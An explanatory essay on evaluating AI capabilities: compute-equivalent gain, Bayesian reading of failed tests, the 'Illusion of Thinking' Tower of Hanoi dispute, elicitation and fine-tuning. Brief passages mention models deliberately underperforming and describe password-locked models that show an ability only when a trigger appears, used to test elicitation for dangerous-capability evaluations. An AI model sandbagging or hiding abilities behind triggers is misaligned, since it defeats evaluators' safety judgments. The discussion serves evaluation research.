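None of these methods puts improvements on different tasks into a common unit. Ten points on a coding test and ten points on a quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It is the factor by which developers would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the harness.

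If S(C) is the score of a plain model trained with an amount of compute C, and S<sup>+</sup>(C) is its score with the improvement, then

gain = C\* / C, where S(C\*) = S<sup>+</sup>(C)

Suppose plain models score 10 points higher for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a harness adds 7 points. Gaining 7 points through training would take about five times as much compute (10<sup>0.7</sup>), so the harness has a gain of about 5. A harness that added 13 points would have a gain of about 20.

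Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results for prompting methods, tools, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. Most of these techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning, where it was used, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures describe the models of 2023.

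The measure shows how much a developer can add after training, but the number depends heavily on the task. If scores on another benchmark rise by only 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the same 7-point improvement is equivalent to using about 25 times the compute (10<sup>1.4</sup>). The number is larger there because extra training helps less, not because the harness is better.

The calculation also requires a series of plain models that differ mainly in training compute and whose scores rise steadily. No such series existed for ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1% without a harness. Nobody could have estimated how much more training Opus 4.6 needed to get from 0% to 97.1% on TR87, because the available scores didn't show where the curve would begin to rise.

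## What a failed task shows about ability

A failing score alone usually can't show whether a model lacks an ability or only the means to use it. One example is Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0% on an ARC-AGI-3 game without a harness.

A task nearly always requires more than the ability it is meant to test. To solve a written arithmetic problem, a model has to understand the question, keep track of intermediate results, do the sums and give the answer in the requested form. A right answer suggests that the model managed all four, but a wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed. If a model manages each of the four 90% of the time, independently, it will fail about 34% of the problems, although its sums are wrong in only 10%.

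### How far a failure should lower confidence

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. The odds that a system has an ability are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. After a failure,

new odds = old odds × P(failure | able) / P(failure | unable)

Evaluators tend to overlook P(failure | able), which is how often a system that has the ability would still fail the test. Suppose a system without the ability would fail 99% of the time, and an evaluator starts out 50% confident that the system being tested has it.

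| How often an able system fails | Confidence after a failure | Confidence after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 99% |
| 63% | 39% | 97% |
| 95% | 49% | 83% |

Success is strong evidence of the ability in every row, because systems without the ability hardly ever succeed, but failure is strong evidence of its absence only in the top row.

However, failure is sometimes the stronger evidence. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a system without the ability succeeds 25% of the time by guessing. If a system with the ability fails 5% of the time, an evaluator who starts out 50% confident that a system has the ability should be 79% confident after a success and 6% confident after a failure.

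Repeated failures add evidence against an ability only if they could have had different causes. In the middle row, ten failures in a row would lower confidence that the system has the ability to about 1% if able systems failed independently and by chance. If instead 63% of able systems always failed because of the answer format and the rest never failed, ten failures would leave confidence at about 41%. The evaluator would then learn more by changing the format than by repeating the test.

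### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to deal with failures that don't reflect a lack of knowledge or ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urges AI researchers to adopt their methods. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they evidently expect objects to fall. They drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall.

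Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. That result is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

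Firestone recommends three ways of making comparisons fairer, all of which researchers had already tried in image recognition. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Engineers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people see no change but a neural network classifies it as a dog. When researchers filtered the networks' input through a model of the human retina, the alterations needed to fool the networks looked doglike to people too.

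Evaluators can also test people under the same limitation as a machine. Neural networks had confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they could choose only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. Beating chance is a low standard, so the limited labels probably explain only some of the odd answers.

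Researchers can also test people and networks on different material, chosen to suit each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops abruptly once the patch shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, but the experimenters had selected the patches to suit people. With patches selected for networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped abruptly.

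Some failures persist even when the test is fair. Nine networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The people and the networks chose between the same two answers, and the images were very simple. This is strong evidence that those networks could not learn the relation efficiently, but it is little evidence about today's models, which have different designs.

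### Formats that hide abilities in smaller models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, examined whether such obstacles hurt weak models more than strong ones. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters on four abilities, using a harder and an easier format for each. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the task is to find the price of the coat, which is $1.50. The model had to write the answer in the harder format, while in the easier one the researchers checked whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting wrong one.

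Models usually did better with the easier format. The last column shows whether this advantage shrank as models got larger. Here, *p* is the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

| Ability | Harder format | Easier format | Advantage shrank with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the answer | Compare listed answers | Yes (*p* = 0.009) |
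| Trick questions | Write the answer | Compare two answers | Not significantly |
| Predicting a passage's last word | Ask the model in words | Measure the word's probability | Yes (*p* = 0.005) |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Ask the model in words | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (*p* = 0.046) |

They also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten stages of its training. On the digit patterns and word prediction, it improved earlier in the easier format.

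Guessing may explain part of the result for digit patterns. A model with no ability scores about zero when it has to write the answer but gets some items right when it chooses from a list. The easier format would therefore give weak models higher scores even if the harder one didn't understate their ability. This objection doesn't apply to grammar, where guessing gives 50% in both formats, or to word prediction, where the researchers measured probabilities rather than right answers. Word prediction is the best evidence of the four, since the grammar result is only just significant.

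The models in this study are now old and small, but a task's format can still hide some of a larger model's ability. In the 2025 ConceptARC tests, for example, o3 stated the intended rule for many more of the image puzzles than it solved.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, became the best-known argument from failure. It gave puzzles of increasing size to models trained to reason at length. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves. The model had to list every move, and a single illegal one counted as failure.

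Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could solve small puzzles, but their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help. The models also began to reason less as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of room to continue. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "truly embarrassing" that language models could not reliably solve a puzzle whose solution is freely available as code.

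In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. The complaint about another of Apple's puzzles was plainly right. That puzzle asks how pairs of actors and agents can cross a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models lost marks for not doing it. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version, but noted that the models had already mostly failed with three pairs.

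Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi answers were too long to write out, but this does not explain why the models failed at the sizes they did. Each move takes about ten tokens, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce 64,000 tokens, enough for about 6,400 moves.

| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens for the final answer | Where Claude's first error typically came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Around move 40 to 50 |
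| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Sometimes before move 50 |

The answer would have exceeded the limit only at 13 disks, and Apple's revised version stops at 12. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came before the limit, but suggests that the models chose to stop. He quotes one that abbreviated its answer "to avoid making this too long". Models do cut answers short this way, but that cannot explain an illegal move early in the list.

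Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The program is a standard exercise that the models had probably seen many times. The test shows that they knew a method, but lacking one was never their main difficulty, since they also failed when Apple gave them the method.

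But Apple's evidence that the models could not follow instructions is narrower than it looks. To show that the result was not limited to Hanoi, the researchers also supplied an algorithm for a puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers. The Hanoi algorithm sets out the moves directly, while the checkers algorithm tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so following it still requires a long search.

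### What later tests found

Asking a model for only a few moves at a time removes answer length as a possible cause of failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on the Tower of Hanoi, and the model still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely.

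On solvable river crossings, the same model did well with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It also solved the crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, which the models Apple tested had failed. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty, and success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds.

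Accumulated small errors could explain the Hanoi collapse. Lawsen calculates that a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has less than a 37% chance of producing 10,000 in a row without a mistake. A ten-disk solution takes about that many tokens, so such a model would fail at least 63% of the time, as in the middle row of the Bayesian table. The models Apple tested must have been less accurate than that, since their first errors usually came within about 100 moves.

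Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that multiplying independent chances in this way fits the data poorly. They propose that slight errors in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that picks out relevant earlier text, build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

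accuracy = 1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>

where *c* is the length of the task. The table uses *r* = 0.0001 and compares the result with independent errors, set to give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Accuracy stays near 100% and then falls quickly, which looks like a sudden loss of ability even though the model's method has not changed. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted well but failed completely in one case. The formula also suggests an answer to one of Apple's arguments. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had shown that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, but doing so would not remove errors inside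 the network.

If errors accumulate, then shorter pieces of work and frequent checks should prevent the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves into single moves. Each call to a model saw only the current position and proposed one move. The system discarded suspicious replies, such as badly formatted ones, and kept asking until one move was *k* votes ahead of any other. If the right move competes with a single wrong one and each vote is right with probability *p*, the chance of choosing correctly is

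1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)<sup>k</sup>)

If *p* is 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk puzzle without error, and a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The real system made no errors, and fairly small models without long reasoning were enough.

People had divided the task into steps, and the software kept the models on track, so the models did not succeed alone. But the result shows that even modest models could choose the next move. Apple's tests had found a real limit on how long models could work by themselves without a mistake, but they were poor evidence that the models could not reason about the puzzle. A test can separate these two problems more directly by asking for both each move and the resulting position, as *LEAD* (2026) does, because a model may choose the right move and then record the wrong position.

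Results from newer models are mixed. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently found close to the shortest solutions in Blocks World, another of Apple's four puzzles. Its reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, without the decline that Apple had observed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests include Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, still describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once a puzzle requires more moves than a model can keep track of.

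### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators can rewrite the prompt, provide tools, allow more attempts or fine-tune the model. They can also change its memory settings, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Each method makes a capable model less likely to fail, so if a model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

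A model may need several tries to solve a task with a tool. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) let a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, write and run programs to predict the next step of a long computation. One program was often not enough for the longest computations, but accuracy rose when the model could repeatedly run and revise its code. An evaluator who allowed only one program would have underestimated the model.

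Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools, comparing their use to a student using software to do an integration exam. Excluding tools makes sense when the claim is about a model's ability to work through steps unaided. A company that only wants the puzzle solved should allow them.

More attempts can reveal an ability that appears only occasionally. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will succeed. Shojaee and colleagues found that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, models without long reasoning did about as well as reasoning versions when they could generate the same total amount of text over repeated attempts. The reasoning versions were clearly better on the harder AIME problems.

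Allowing many attempts also lets a system succeed by luck. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. And someone who cannot recognise the right answer among 50 attempts gets little use from it.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which makes its failures weaker evidence still.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

Fine-tuning can make a large difference, but it is the hardest method to interpret, because enough examples can teach a model something it could not do before. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested how few examples are enough to reveal an existing ability, using models that showed a known ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning them on good examples without the password restored nearly the full ability on every task except writing critiques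 of code, and 512 examples were not much better than four.

Four examples contain too little information to teach a difficult skill, so the fine-tuning must have brought out an ability the model already had. Evaluators don't know an ordinary model's hidden level of ability in advance, so they need a comparison. Suppose a model's score on chemistry problems rises from 5% to 70% after fine-tuning on eight examples. If a similar model with no training in chemistry needs 5,000 examples to reach 70%, nearly all of the first model's ability was present before the fine-tuning. If the untrained model needs only ten, the eight examples probably taught the skill, which must have been easy to learn.

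Such an untrained model is expensive to build, so evaluators may have to use an older or smaller one. They can also look at how the score rises as the model trains on more examples. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) found that about 1,000 sentences were generally enough to adapt two 7-billion-parameter models to the required form of answer. A quick rise that soon levels off suggests a model has learned how to respond, while a long, steady climb suggests it is still learning the subject. This is only a rough guide, since a model can also learn a simple subject from few examples.

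*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for the distinction, based on description length. Chollet uses the same general idea to measure priors and experience.

Evaluators can also check whether the improvement extends to cases the examples did not cover. If fine-tuning on eight problems about acids also improves a model's answers about metals and polymers, the examples are very unlikely to have taught it that chemistry. If only the answers about acids improve, the model may have learned a few facts or a routine from the examples. Either result can mislead, because well-taught skills also transfer, and fine-tuning might bring out only the part of an existing ability that the examples use.

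By these standards, one of Firestone's examples looks doubtful. Image networks used to classify a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. After researchers trained networks on a new set of images in which texture was no help, those networks classified such pictures by shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along but did not need to. However, a full course of training could equally well have taught them to use it. The result shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape, but not that the original networks already had the ability.

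### Concluding that an ability is absent

Developers use elicitation to support claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for abilities relevant to weapons and cyberattacks after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that models fine-tuned on examples from a weaker model did better than that weaker model but did not reach their own full ability. A low score after such fine-tuning could therefore reflect the quality of the examples.

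The same kind of experiment can estimate how often able systems fail, which is the number needed for the Bayesian calculation. Suppose evaluators apply their whole elicitation procedure to 20 models known to have a hidden ability. If it recovers the ability in 19 of them, able systems fail about 5% of the time, and a failure by a new model lowers confidence that it has the ability from 50% to about 5%. If it recovers the ability in only ten, the same failure lowers confidence to 34%. The estimate is rough with so few models, and it assumes that a deliberately hidden ability is about as hard to recover as one that a model never had occasion to show.
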